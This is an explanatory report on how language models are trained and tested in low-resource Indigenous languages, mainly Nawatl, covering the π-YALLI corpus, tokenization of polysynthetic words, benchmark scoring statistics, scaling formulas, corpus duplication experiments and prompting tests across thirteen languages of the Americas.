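# Measuring Language Models in Low-Resource Indigenous Languages

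## What makes a language low-resource, and how a test score is produced

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training and testing language models, however many people speak it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots and many machine translators. They learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing, and their ability in a language depends heavily on how much of that writing is in that language. Most Indigenous languages of the Americas are low-resource. *En conferencia, debaten los retos de las lenguas indígenas* (2026), a bulletin from Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH), reports that AI systems can draw on millions of texts and databases in dominant languages, while the continent's Indigenous languages barely appear.

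Models usually score lower in low-resource Indigenous languages than in English or Spanish. Some of the gap exists because the models are less capable in these languages, and some comes from the tests, which are often tiny, translated, or scored by methods designed for other kinds of language. The main example here is Nawatl (also spelled Nahuatl), a Mexican language, because researchers have built both a text collection and a test for it.

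### Speakers and text

Nawatl has more speakers than any other Indigenous language in Mexico. *Población indígena hablante de náhuatl en México 2010 2020* reports 1,651,958 speakers aged three and over in 2020, up from 1,586,884 in 2010. INEGI (2024), the national statistics office, puts Nawatl speakers at 23.6% of Mexico's Indigenous-language speakers, followed by Maya speakers at 12.4%. Cuarto Poder's *Volver a conocernos* reports that Nawatl also ranked first in a national survey in late 2025, which found more than 7.4 million Indigenous-language speakers in total.

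The amount of text is out of all proportion to these numbers. The main Nawatl corpus (a collection of texts for study or training) is π-YALLI. It held about 1.9 million words when Torres-Moreno, Guzmán-Landa and colleagues introduced it in *π-YALLI* (2024). By 2026 it had grown to about 6.6 million, as Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?* That comes to roughly four words per speaker. A large language model, by the same authors' estimate, often needs hundreds of millions or even billions of words, and commercial chat models now train on far more. Even the smaller neural models that represent a word according to its sentence need between 10 and 100 million tokens before their representations become stable. (A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a model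 reads and writes as one unit.)

Torres-Moreno and colleagues prefer to describe Nawatl using a classification from Vincent Berment's 2004 thesis, which sorts languages into poorly, moderately and very well equipped with computing resources. They avoid calling Nawatl a minority language because they think the label invites biased readings. The classification does not depend on the number of speakers, so a language with well over a million speakers can still belong in the lowest class.

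Nawatl also has many varieties to collect. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues count 29 recognised varieties across four regions of Mexico (Western, Central, Eastern and Huasteca), with differences in spelling and vocabulary, while Indigenous Mexico's *How Many Languages Are Spoken in Mexico?* lists 30. Much of π-YALLI is in Central Nawatl, a group of varieties also used for the language's main sentence-ranking test. A good score on that test is therefore evidence of how well a model handles Central Nawatl, and weaker evidence of how well it would work for a speaker from the Huasteca.

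Other Indigenous languages differ from Nawatl and from one another. *Poblacion indigena. Caracteristicas sociodemograficas 2020* (2024), from Mexico's national population council (Conapo), gives 68 language groupings in the country, with 364 variants. Some are very small. Mam, a Mayan language spoken along the Guatemalan border, had about 9,800 speakers on the Mexican side in 2020, about half the 2005 figure, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mam ethnic group at risk of disappearing in southern Mexico*. Many of these languages have far less digital text than Nawatl, which has its own Wikipedia. Mixtec and Zapotec languages use pitch to tell words apart, and a result about long Nawatl words may not apply to them.

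### Long words and several spellings

Nawatl is a polysynthetic language, one that packs into a single word what English says in a phrase or sentence. Torres-Moreno and colleagues take apart the verb *timitzoncochtiah*, which means roughly "we make you sleep far away":

| Part | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| ti | we |
| mitz | you (the person acted on) |
| on | direction, here "far away" |
| cochi | sleep |
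| tia | make someone do it |
| h | plural |

The verb root *cochi* loses its last vowel before *tia*, so even a reader who knows all six parts will not find them all intact in the word. The meaning of one part can also depend on another at the far end of the word. In the grammar rules of *Two New Context-Free Nahuatl Grammars for Automatic Corpora Expansion* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno et al., 2025), which cover only singular verbs, the prefix *ti* means "you". In *timitzoncochtiah* it means "we", and the plural *h* at the end helps signal this. Nouns are built in a similar way. For example, *cuauhtochtontli*, "little wild rabbit", joins the words for wood and rabbit to a diminutive and a noun ending.

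This complicates comparisons of corpus size. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues note that one Nawatl word can express what takes five or six words in a language of another type. If every word in π-YALLI did so, its 6.6 million words would correspond to about 33 to 40 million English words. Many Nawatl words express much less, so this estimate is an upper limit, and it is still well short of hundreds of millions.

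Long words also repeat less often. An English corpus contains "we", "you" and "sleep" many thousands of times each, in many different contexts. The full form *timitzoncochtiah* may occur once in a Nawatl corpus, or never, although its parts are common. A program that treats each string of letters between spaces as a separate item can learn almost nothing from a form that occurs only once.

Nawatl has several writing systems and no agreed standard, so spelling differences divide the evidence further. The word for "eagle" is *cuauhtli* in the older spelling and *kwawtli* in the items of the 2024 test. The word list in the 2025 grammar paper mixes conventions, writing the same sound as *w* in *siwatl* (woman) and *hu* in *chihua* (do). A program that compares letters treats different spellings as different words, so a model can lose points for an answer that a speaker would accept.

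Little Nawatl text exists, partly because people use the language mainly in speech, and some of that text is not close to present-day use. The corpus includes some writing in *tecpillahtolli*, a learned register that authors and printers used from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. The 2025 grammar paper similarly objects that *Axolotl*, a Spanish–Nawatl collection from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, contains mostly historical texts and was not designed for people who speak and write Nawatl today. Online publishing in Nawatl is growing, but the material is spread across many sites and varieties.

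### From a test item to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. An invented example asks which of four words names an animal: (a) *kalli*, (b) *xokotl*, (c) *tochin* or (d) *nakatl*. The words mean house, fruit, rabbit and meat, so the item's writer records (c) as the correct answer. A program puts the question and options into a prompt, adds an instruction such as "answer with one letter", and splits the text into tokens for the model. The model then writes a reply. In another common set-up, the program instead checks which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. In either case, the program compares the letter with the recorded answer and enters a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. Accuracy is the share of 1s over all the items.

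Several choices in how a test is given and scored can change the same model's score. The instruction may be in Nawatl, Spanish or English. The scoring method also matters. If the model replies *tochtli*, another form of the word for rabbit, it has identified the right animal, but a program that looks only for the letter of an answer choice will still record a 0.

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. With four options this is 25%, and with two it is 50%. A model at 40% on the four-option test therefore seems to know something. Whether it does depends on the number of items. Suppose that the test has 30 and the model gets 12 right. A confidence interval gives the range of true scores compatible with a score observed on a limited number of items, where the "true score" is what the model would get on an endless supply of similar ones.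 For an accuracy *p* on *n* items, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 22% to 58%. It includes 25%, the score expected from guessing, so guessing could plausibly have produced the result. The same 40% on 1,000 items gives an interval from 37% to 43%, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. For a low-resource language this is a lot of work, because someone who knows the language well has to write or check each item.

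The interval around a test score accounts only for random variation in which questions were selected. If a translator has garbled a tenth of the questions, adding more from the same translator will narrow the interval without correcting the error in the score.

Some tests have no single right answer. In the sentence-ranking test for Nawatl, a model ranks five candidate sentences by how close they are in meaning to a reference sentence. The scoring program uses Kendall's τ (tau) to compare the model's ranking with one from native speakers. The score runs from −1 for reversed rankings, through 0 for unrelated rankings, to 1 for identical ones.

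Single words make the arithmetic easier to follow. Torres-Moreno and colleagues explain their earlier word-ranking test with the reference *tototl*, "bird", and three candidates: eagle, coyote and *tepostototl*, "aeroplane", which contains the word for bird. In their illustration two judges place the eagle nearest to the bird and the third prefers the aeroplane, which is a reasonable choice for anyone who attends to the form of the word. Add "rabbit" and "house" to make five candidates, and suppose that the two orders come out as follows:

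| | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | eagle | aeroplane | coyote | rabbit | house |
| Model | aeroplane | eagle | coyote | house | rabbit |

Five candidates form ten pairs. For each pair, the program checks whether the model and the speakers agree on which of the two is nearer to "bird". They disagree about eagle and aeroplane and about rabbit and house, and they agree about the other eight pairs. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total:

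τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

A τ of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of the pairs agree, and a τ of 0.2 means that 60% do. Every reversed pair lowers τ by the same amount, so swapping rabbit and house, which few people would mind, lowers it as much as swapping the top two candidates.

The chance level for τ is 0, which is the average over all possible orders. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them contain at most two reversed pairs, so a random order reaches 0.6 or better about 12% of the time. Because τ from a single item is very little evidence of a model's ability, researchers average it over all the items in a test. This average also has a confidence interval, which is wide when there are few items.

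### Measured gap and capability gap

In another invented example, a model answers 100 four-option questions in Spanish and gets 80 right, then answers the same questions in a Nawatl translation and gets 50 right. The measured gap is the difference between a model's scores in two languages, whatever its cause, and here it is 30 points.

Two Nawatl speakers review the 50 failures. In nine, the translator chose a word that changed the question, and the model answers all nine correctly once the speakers fix the wording. In six more, the model had given the correct answer as a Nawatl word, but the program accepted only a letter. Correcting these faults raises the score from 50 to 65, which is 15 points below the Spanish score of 80. If the Spanish test has no such faults and the speakers have missed none, those 15 points are the capability gap, the part of the measured gap that reflects what the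 model can do rather than how it was tested. Separating the two parts required people who could read Nawatl and had access to the individual answers, because the original scores alone don't show the split.

Faults in a test can also raise a model's score. If a translator leaves the key terms of a question in Spanish, the question becomes easier for a model that is strong in Spanish, and the measured gap between languages then understates the difference in the model's ability.

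It is sometimes hard to tell whether the test or the model is at fault for a wrong answer. If a model fails an item because the spelling is unfamiliar, a researcher could blame the test for using only one of several spellings, while a speaker who writes that way every day could reasonably blame the model. Who is right depends on what the score is for, and describing a test as a measure of "Nawatl" without naming a variety and a spelling doesn't settle the question.

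The question for the evidence that follows is how much of the measured gap is a capability gap.

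## Experiments that vary the amount of training text

A training experiment varies the amount of training text and keeps the test fixed. If the model trained on more text scores higher, a clumsy translation or an awkward scoring rule cannot fully explain the difference, because both models were tested on the same items. Such experiments are the most direct evidence that part of the measured gap is a capability gap. But nearly all of them use languages with far more text than Nawatl, and the one on Nawatl relies on a very small test.

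Most of the experiments measure loss instead of accuracy. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, measured on text it did not see in training, so a lower loss is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Researchers can compute a loss without questions, answer keys or translators, which makes it attractive for languages that lack them. Losses are harder to compare across languages because they also depend on the size of the tokens and how predictable the text is.

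### Why scarce text lowers performance

Each time a token occurs in the training text, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable in similar contexts. A common English word leads to many thousands of these adjustments from varied sentences, so the quirks of any one sentence average out. If a Nawatl verb form occurs only once, the model is adjusted for it only once, which links it to whatever words happened to be next to it.

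Parts of the word that recur elsewhere, such as *mitz* ("you"), could make up for this. Whether the model can use them depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text. The tokenizer keeps the most frequent character sequences in the sample, up to a fixed number, and splits everything else into shorter pieces. A tokenizer built from mainly English and Spanish text has pieces such as *ing* and *ción*, but probably not *mitz*. The last column below shows an invented example of this problem.

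| Word | Grammatical parts | Pieces from a tokenizer built on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| *timitzoncochtiah*, "we make you sleep far away" | ti, mitz, on, coch, tia, h | tim, itz, onc, och, tiah |
| *mitzitta*, "he or she sees you" | mitz, itta | mit, zit, ta |

Both words contain *mitz*, but they share no piece in the last column, so what the model learns about "you" from one word helps little with the other. The extra pieces also make the model more expensive to use. A tokenizer trained on Nawatl would split words better, but not perfectly, because it would choose pieces by frequency rather than grammar, and different spellings of the same prefix would divide that prefix's count.

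In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models on one language at a time, once with a tokenizer vocabulary made for that language and once with a multilingual one. Models with the multilingual vocabulary needed more computation to reach the same loss. The increase was largest for English, so the result does not show that sharing a tokenizer hurts low-resource languages most. None of the six languages tested is polysynthetic.

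Scarce text also covers few subjects. Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *A First Context-Free Grammar Applied to Nawatl Corpora Augmentation*, break down a version of π-YALLI with about 6.1 million words. These are its largest categories and a few of the smallest:

| Subject | Documents | Words | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 29 | 3,308,363 | 54% |
| Literature | 52 | 881,369 | 14% |
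| History | 54 | 645,406 | 11% |
| Linguistics | 9 | 368,511 | 6% |
| Law | 20 | 341,945 | 6% |
| Education | 67 | 276,763 | 5% |
| Wikipedia | 4,298 | 194,292 | 3% |
| Medicine | 4 | 14,248 | 0.2% |
| Agriculture | 3 | 7,828 | 0.1% |
| Science and technology | 1 | 518 | 0.01% |

This corpus gives a model many examples of writing about God and very few descriptions of a fever or a telephone. It has not become more balanced as it has grown, since religious texts may account for up to four-fifths of the words added since the first version of 2024. The corpus is also uneven across varieties of Nawatl. Central Nawatl has by far the most documents, but only four of the 29 religious documents, which contain over half the words, are in that variety. Fourteen are in classical Nawatl, the older written language.

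### The scaling formula

Researchers summarise the effect of text size in a scaling formula, an equation that they fit to the losses of many training runs:

L(D) = E + B/D^β

Here *L* is the loss and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second part, the data term, is the extra loss from having limited text, and the exponent β (beta) sets how fast it shrinks as the text grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, obtained E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The version here leaves out their term for model size, which becomes small for very large models.

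Nawatl has 6.6 million words of text in π-YALLI, 100,000 times fewer than a language with 660 billion. If each word is treated as one token for simplicity, D^0.28 is about 2,039 for the language with more text, and the data term is 410.7/2,039, or 0.20. For Nawatl, D^0.28 is about 81 and the data term is 5.06, about 25 times larger, because 100,000^0.28 is about 25. Adding *E* gives losses of 1.89 and 6.75. These correspond to perplexities of about 7 and 850, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

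Adding text also reduces the data term slowly. Doubling a corpus cuts the term by about 18%, and halving the term takes roughly twelve times as much text.

These numbers are very uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants mainly on English, using training texts of billions of tokens. They found similar behaviour when they repeated part of the analysis on a collection of web pages and on program code, but we can't infer much about another human language from either. The result is also very sensitive to β. Longpre and colleagues fitted β separately for six languages and got 0.26 for Swahili, 0.41 for English and 0.64 for French. With 100,000 times less text, those values would multiply the data term by about 20, 110 and 1,600.

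The spread probably reflects unstable fits more than real differences between the languages, whose curves Longpre and colleagues describe as nearly parallel. Their value for English ranged from 0.16 to 0.63, depending on the vocabulary and the mix of languages in training. Their Swahili fit put *E* at zero, which would make Swahili perfectly predictable given enough text and a large enough model. The original constants are also in doubt. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, put B at about 2,085, five times the first estimate, and found a significantly different β. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate as the runs being predicted get further in computing power from the runs used to fit it.

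The factor of 25 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for Nawatl. The fits all show that loss falls as the amount of training text grows, and that each further improvement takes more text than the last. They support the existence of a capability gap but don't measure it in benchmark points, because they don't relate loss to benchmark scores.

### Copying the Nawatl corpus

Collecting twelve times as much Nawatl text is not feasible for now, so Guzmán-Landa and colleagues tried repeating the text they had. In languages with plentiful text, developers usually remove duplicates, because heavy repetition can lead a model to memorise sentences. The team instead joined identical copies of π-YALLI into corpora 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 times its size, the largest with about 198 million words.

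The team trained static embeddings on each corpus. These represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. Word2Vec learns one list per word. FastText also learns lists for character sequences inside words, so it can use what it learns from more common verb forms to represent rare forms with the same parts. Both methods have a skip-gram version, which predicts the surrounding words from the middle word, and a CBOW version, which predicts the middle word from the surrounding words. GloVe learns from counts of which words occur together. The team trained each method five times per corpus size and averaged the scores on a test with 30 sets of five sentences, which native speakers had ranked by meaning.

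| Method | τ with one copy | Best τ | Copies at best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, skip-gram | 0.459 | 0.495 | 10 |
| Word2Vec, skip-gram | 0.357 | 0.483 | 22 |
| FastText, CBOW | 0.345 | 0.393 | 8 |
| Word2Vec, CBOW | 0.220 | 0.257 | 20 |
| GloVe | 0.209 | 0.216 | 6 |

FastText outperformed Word2Vec when trained on a single copy of the text, which fits the idea that parts of words carry much of the information in Nawatl. Adding copies almost removed that lead in the skip-gram versions but not in the CBOW versions. No method performed its best with the full 30 copies.

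The test has 30 sets of five sentences, which give 300 pairs to put in order. FastText's gain of 0.036 amounts to about five more pairs in the right order, which is too few to be reliable. Word2Vec's gain of 0.126 amounts to about 19. The team also picked the best of 16 corpus sizes using the same test that supplied the score, which inflates the best score. Word2Vec's improvement is more convincing because its score rose steadily as the number of copies increased from one to 16.

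Copying adds no new sentences, so any benefit must come from how the programs handle a small corpus. Copying may help by giving the program more training, since ten copies mean ten times as many passes over the same text. It may also keep rare words from being ignored. Standard versions of Word2Vec and FastText ignore words that occur fewer than five times, unless the user changes the setting, so five copies are enough to keep every word in the corpus. FastText can still build a list for an ignored word from its character sequences, which would explain why it gained less than Word2Vec in the skip-gram versions, though not why it gained slightly more in the CBOW versions. If these explanations are right, a lower threshold and longer training would give the same benefit without copying, but the experiment did not test this.

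The team also tested embeddings that other developers had trained on the Nawatl Wikipedia or on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. These scored only about 0.24. Corpus size probably plays a part, since the Wikipedia articles in π-YALLI contain only about 194,000 words. Wikipedia also mixes varieties, and spelling could matter as much as size, because Word2Vec can't use an embedding learned for *cuauhtli* when the test spells the word *kwawtli*.

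Adding new text may improve scores more than duplicating existing text. In their 2025 paper on the grammar, Guzmán-Landa and colleagues report that FastText scored 0.467 when trained on 6.1 million words of π-YALLI and 0.513 on 6.6 million. The extra half a million words raised the score by 0.046, compared with 0.036 for nine extra copies of the whole corpus. The comparison is loose because the 2025 scores are the highest from repeated tests that each left something out, while the duplication scores are averages of five runs. With about 6.6 million words, FastText scored 0.513 by the first method and 0.459 by the second, a difference larger than either gain.

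### What repetition can and cannot add

For neural language models, the evidence on repetition comes from much larger experiments. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), varying the amount of text and the number of passes through it. Training on the same text for up to four passes worked almost as well as training on new text. A model trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The benefit of further passes fell quickly after about 16.

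They turned this into a formula for the effective amount of text. If a corpus has *U* tokens and the model goes through it once and then *R* more times, the whole is worth

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

tokens of new text, where 15 is the constant that fitted their runs. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the corpus, ten passes 7.8 times and thirty passes 13.8 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

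For π-YALLI the ceiling would be about 106 million words. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the Nawatl data term would then fall from 5.06 to about 2.3, still more than eleven times the term for the language with 660 billion words. This estimate may be optimistic, because the smallest corpus in Muennighoff and colleagues' main comparison of model sizes and passes had 100 million tokens, some fifteen times the word count of π-YALLI, and static embeddings may not follow the same curve.

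Four passes became a rule of thumb. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) still describes it as a widely cited limit, but also cites gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which studied scarce German, French and Swahili text within larger training mixtures, suggests that no single number fits every case. The best number of repetitions rose with the total amount of training and fell with the size of the scarce corpus, which favours more passes for a corpus as small as π-YALLI. Smaller models also tolerated more repetition.

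The quality of the repeated text matters too. In German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that 3.6 passes over carefully selected text gave better results than one pass over a more varied collection. By contrast, *EstLLM* (2026) found no benefit beyond one pass when it continued training Llama 3.1, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, on Estonian text. That pass raised average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 54.0% to 69.5%. The most useful Estonian corpus was smaller than the alternatives. One of the larger web collections contained many low-quality machine-translated sites, which is a reason for caution about adding unfiltered web text to an Indigenous-language corpus.

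Training on the same text repeatedly adds no new content. A model that sees a 518-word text on science and technology thirty times has still seen only one text, and it sees a verb form that occurs in one sentence in only one context. Repetition can also do harm. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the loss fell and then rose, and *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models reach this point after fewer passes.

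### How other languages help or hinder

Text in other languages can supply some of what repetition cannot, because languages share subjects, names and sentence structures. It also takes up some of the model's capacity. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) studied both effects in 252 languages. They trained 1,989 small models on one language each and 8,454 on a target language plus the ten languages most or least similar to it. Each target language kept the same tokenizer throughout, so changes in how words were split could not explain the results. They then estimated how much extra text in the target language would have had the same effect as adding the other languages.

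For targets with a million tokens, the best mixtures helped as much as adding about 33% more text in the target language when the other languages were similar, and 22% when they were dissimilar. Among the low-resource targets, similarity in sentence structure predicted the benefit better than shared vocabulary did. Targets with a billion tokens did worse in mixtures. Adding a billion tokens from other languages had the same effect as removing 63% of the target's own text, or 88% in the smallest models. Researchers call this loss "the curse of multilinguality". The greater loss in smaller models suggests that limited model capacity was the cause.

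This would help Nawatl modestly. A third more text is about 2.2 million words, which by the scaling formula would cut the data term by about 8%. π-YALLI is also closer in size to the study's 10-million-token setting, where adding a lot of text in other languages hurt all but the largest models. Each added language needed at least 100 million tokens, which excludes the close relatives of Nawatl, and the study included few languages from the Americas. Its largest models had about 45 million parameters, very small by current standards. The curse of multilinguality may be weaker in larger models because they have more capacity.

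The following year the same group released models that avoid the competition by training on only one language each. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,154 of these models, covering 350 languages. The training texts ranged from 5 megabytes to 1 gigabyte, and the largest models had 125 million parameters. In 98 of 204 languages, the Goldfish models had lower perplexity than all four multilingual models in the comparison, which were more than ten times larger. Bigram models, which predict each token from the previous one alone, beat the multilingual model BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages.

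This is less surprising given what those multilingual models were trained on. The training data for one of them, XGLM, contained over 7,000 times more Norwegian than Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, even though Quechua has more speakers.

The advantage of the small models did not extend to reasoning. On a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, where chance is 50%, the Goldfish models averaged 78.8% and Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 78.0%. On Belebele, a reading test where chance is 25%, Goldfish averaged 28.2%, and no multilingual model of similar scale scored above 29%. With every model so close to chance, Belebele cannot show which is more capable.

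The English Goldfish models give an idea of what a model can learn from a few megabytes of text. The one trained on 10 megabytes completed the prompt "Goldfish are" with "a great way to the best way". Grammatical sentences began to appear at 100 megabytes. π-YALLI is now about 50 megabytes, judging by the file size of its first version.

Longpre and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with 774 training runs, models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages, of which they evaluated 48. To measure transfer between two languages, they compared a model trained on an equal mix of both with a model trained on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens. Only half of the bilingual model's training text is in the target language, so it would need 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss if the other language made no difference. If it needs fewer, the other language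 has helped.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, and Spanish for 13. Transfer was better between languages with the same script or from the same family. But the average transfer score was below zero even for pairs with a shared script, so adding a language at random is more likely to slow learning than to speed it up. A language that helped another did not always benefit from it in return. The team measured only 80 of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from a different kind of training run.

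In a separate set of runs, Longpre and colleagues increased the number of languages and gave each an equal share of the text. To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then need 32% less text, because the model learns part of each language from text in the others. Guarani was the only Indigenous language of the Americas in the largest set, which had 50 languages. Real training mixtures are far less equal. In the mixture used to train their general multilingual models, English had a 5% share, while Guerrero Nawatl and Eastern Huasteca Nawatl had about 0.003% and 0.002%.

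A Nawatl model should probably be built from a multilingual model. Continuing to train a multilingual model on the target language gave a lower loss than training from scratch until training had used between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Repeating the π-YALLI corpus, however many times, cannot match even a thousandth of that much text. The Goldfish results do not contradict the case for starting from a multilingual model, because they compare small models with multilingual ones that had no such extra training in the target language.

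Mixing in text from another language can also help from the start of training. *Mix, Don't Tune* treated Arabic as if it had little text and tested models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. Adding English text improved the models more than searching for better training settings did. But Arabic has a lot of text outside the experiment, and a language with little text of its own and no close relatives online may gain less.

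### Text supplied in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put material about the language into the prompt. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The prompts drew on several hundred pages of reference material, including a grammar book, a word list and translated sentences. The team scored translations with chrF, which measures how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' best scores were 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

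This seemed to show that a model could learn a language from explanations, much as a student does. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested this by separating the book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples, and results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A conventional translation model that they trained further on translated sentences performed about as well as a language model with the grammar book in its prompt. Grammatical descriptions were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or labelling the parts of words.

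A new set of translated sentences is likely to help a Nawatl translation system more than a new grammar would. The Axolotl collection already provides sentences paired with translations, though mostly from historical texts.

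## Tests that prompt existing models

Researchers outside companies such as OpenAI or Google cannot change how much Nawatl those companies' models were trained on, and usually don't know the amount, but they can prompt the finished models. This is inexpensive and measures the models people actually use. However, wrong answers are hard to interpret because a model may lack ability in the language, misinterpret the task, or be able to answer but fail to do so in the form the test requires.

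*Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Vasselli, Martínez Peguero et al., 2026) presents the broadest such test for the Americas. It covers 13 languages, from a variety of Chatino with about 5,000 speakers to Quechua with over 7 million, and takes its sentences from AmericasNLP, a yearly competition in language technology for these languages. It reports results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and five smaller open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

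### Naming the language

In the first task, a model reads a sentence of at least five words and identifies its language. The task used 459 sentences per language and had four versions. In the easiest, the model chose between the right language and three major ones, such as English and French. Every model scored at least 94%, but this shows little more than an ability to recognize that a text is not English. In a harder version, the three wrong options were also Indigenous languages, and in another the model chose from all 13 languages plus Spanish. The last version offered no options.

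GPT-4.1 averaged 100%, 81%, 63% and 45% on the four versions. The averages hide very large differences between languages. These are some of its results, in percent:

| Language | No options | 14 options | 14 options, one example of each | 14 options, four examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nawatl | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wayuunaiki | 92 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
| Wixarika | 9 | 37 | 96 | 99 |
| Rarámuri | 5 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
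| Otomí | 1 | 43 | 70 | 71 |
| Awajún | 0 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Chatino | 0 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Bribri | 0 | 9 | 24 | 72 |

All eight models identified Nawatl easily, and the weakest did so 72% of the time. None ever identified Bribri, a language of Costa Rica with about 7,000 speakers.

The results for Awajún, a Peruvian language, depended heavily on the form of the question. GPT-4.1 never named the language without a list of options, but it picked the name from a list of 14 for 79% of the sentences, so it could evidently tell Awajún apart from the other languages. Strict scoring may also have lowered the results without a list. Awajún is also known as Aguaruna, Wixarika as Huichol and Rarámuri as Tarahumara, and Vasselli and colleagues describe no rule for accepting the other name.

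Adding examples to the prompt made a bigger difference. When GPT-4.1 had to choose from 14 languages without examples, it labelled about four-fifths of the Bribri sentences as Otomí. Its accuracy on Bribri rose from 9% to 72% when the prompt included four example sentences from each language, 56 in all.

Besides clarifying the task, the examples show the model what each language looks like. A person who knows no Bribri could match a new sentence to four samples by its accents and letter combinations, and GPT-4.1 may have done much the same. One sample raised Wixarika from 37% to 96%, which suggests that its spelling is distinctive, since nobody could learn much of a language from one sentence. Examples helped the smallest models little or not at all. The 72% therefore shows that GPT-4.1 can recognise written Bribri when it has samples to compare with, but it is not evidence that the model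 understands any Bribri.

### Getting meaning from a sentence

The second task comes closer to testing understanding. Vasselli and colleagues took Spanish sentences that had an Indigenous translation, removed one word from the Spanish and offered four words to fill the gap. In English, one item reads "It has 20 ___ a day", with the options calories, books, volunteers and dollars. The Spanish sentence fits more than one option, but its Guarani translation mentions people who work without pay, which points to "volunteers".

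To make guessing harder, the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, try to fill each gap from the Spanish alone, and discarded the sentences where it succeeded. The same model then wrote the wrong options. Each model tested answered the remaining 5,529 items twice, first with only the Spanish sentence and then with the Indigenous-language sentence as well.

The useful figure is the difference between the two scores, which estimates the effect of adding the Indigenous sentence. A model will get some items right from the Spanish alone, by luck or because it knows which words usually go together. It may also favour an option because of its position, such as the second. Both conditions use the same items and options in the same order, so subtracting one score from the other largely removes these influences.

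The table gives this difference in percentage points. Brackets mark differences that were too small to distinguish from no effect.

| Language | Approximate speakers | Own Wikipedia | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7,200,000 | yes | 45 | 34 | 36 |
| Guarani | 6,500,000 | yes | 42 | 40 | 23 |
| Nawatl | 1,600,000 | yes | 39 | 26 | 29 |
| Aymara | 1,700,000 | yes | 31 | 22 | (3) |
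| Awajún | 53,400 | no | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 26,000 | no | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Otomí | 300,000 | no | 10 | 7 | (1) |
| Wayuunaiki | 420,000 | yes | 9 | (0) | (0) |
| Wixarika | 35,000 | no | 7 | (5) | 6 |
| Bribri | 7,000 | no | (4) | 7 | 6 |
| Chatino | 5,000 | no | (3) | (8) | (−1) |
| Asháninka | 74,500 | no | (1) | (4) | (3) |
| Rarámuri | 70,000 | no | (−1) | (0) | (3) |

With 417 Nawatl items, a gain of 39 points means that Gemini got about 163 more of them right when the prompt included the Nawatl sentence. It must have been able to use something in that sentence. The new wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain the gain, because the Rarámuri prompt also added a second sentence and the name of its language, and the scores there stayed the same.

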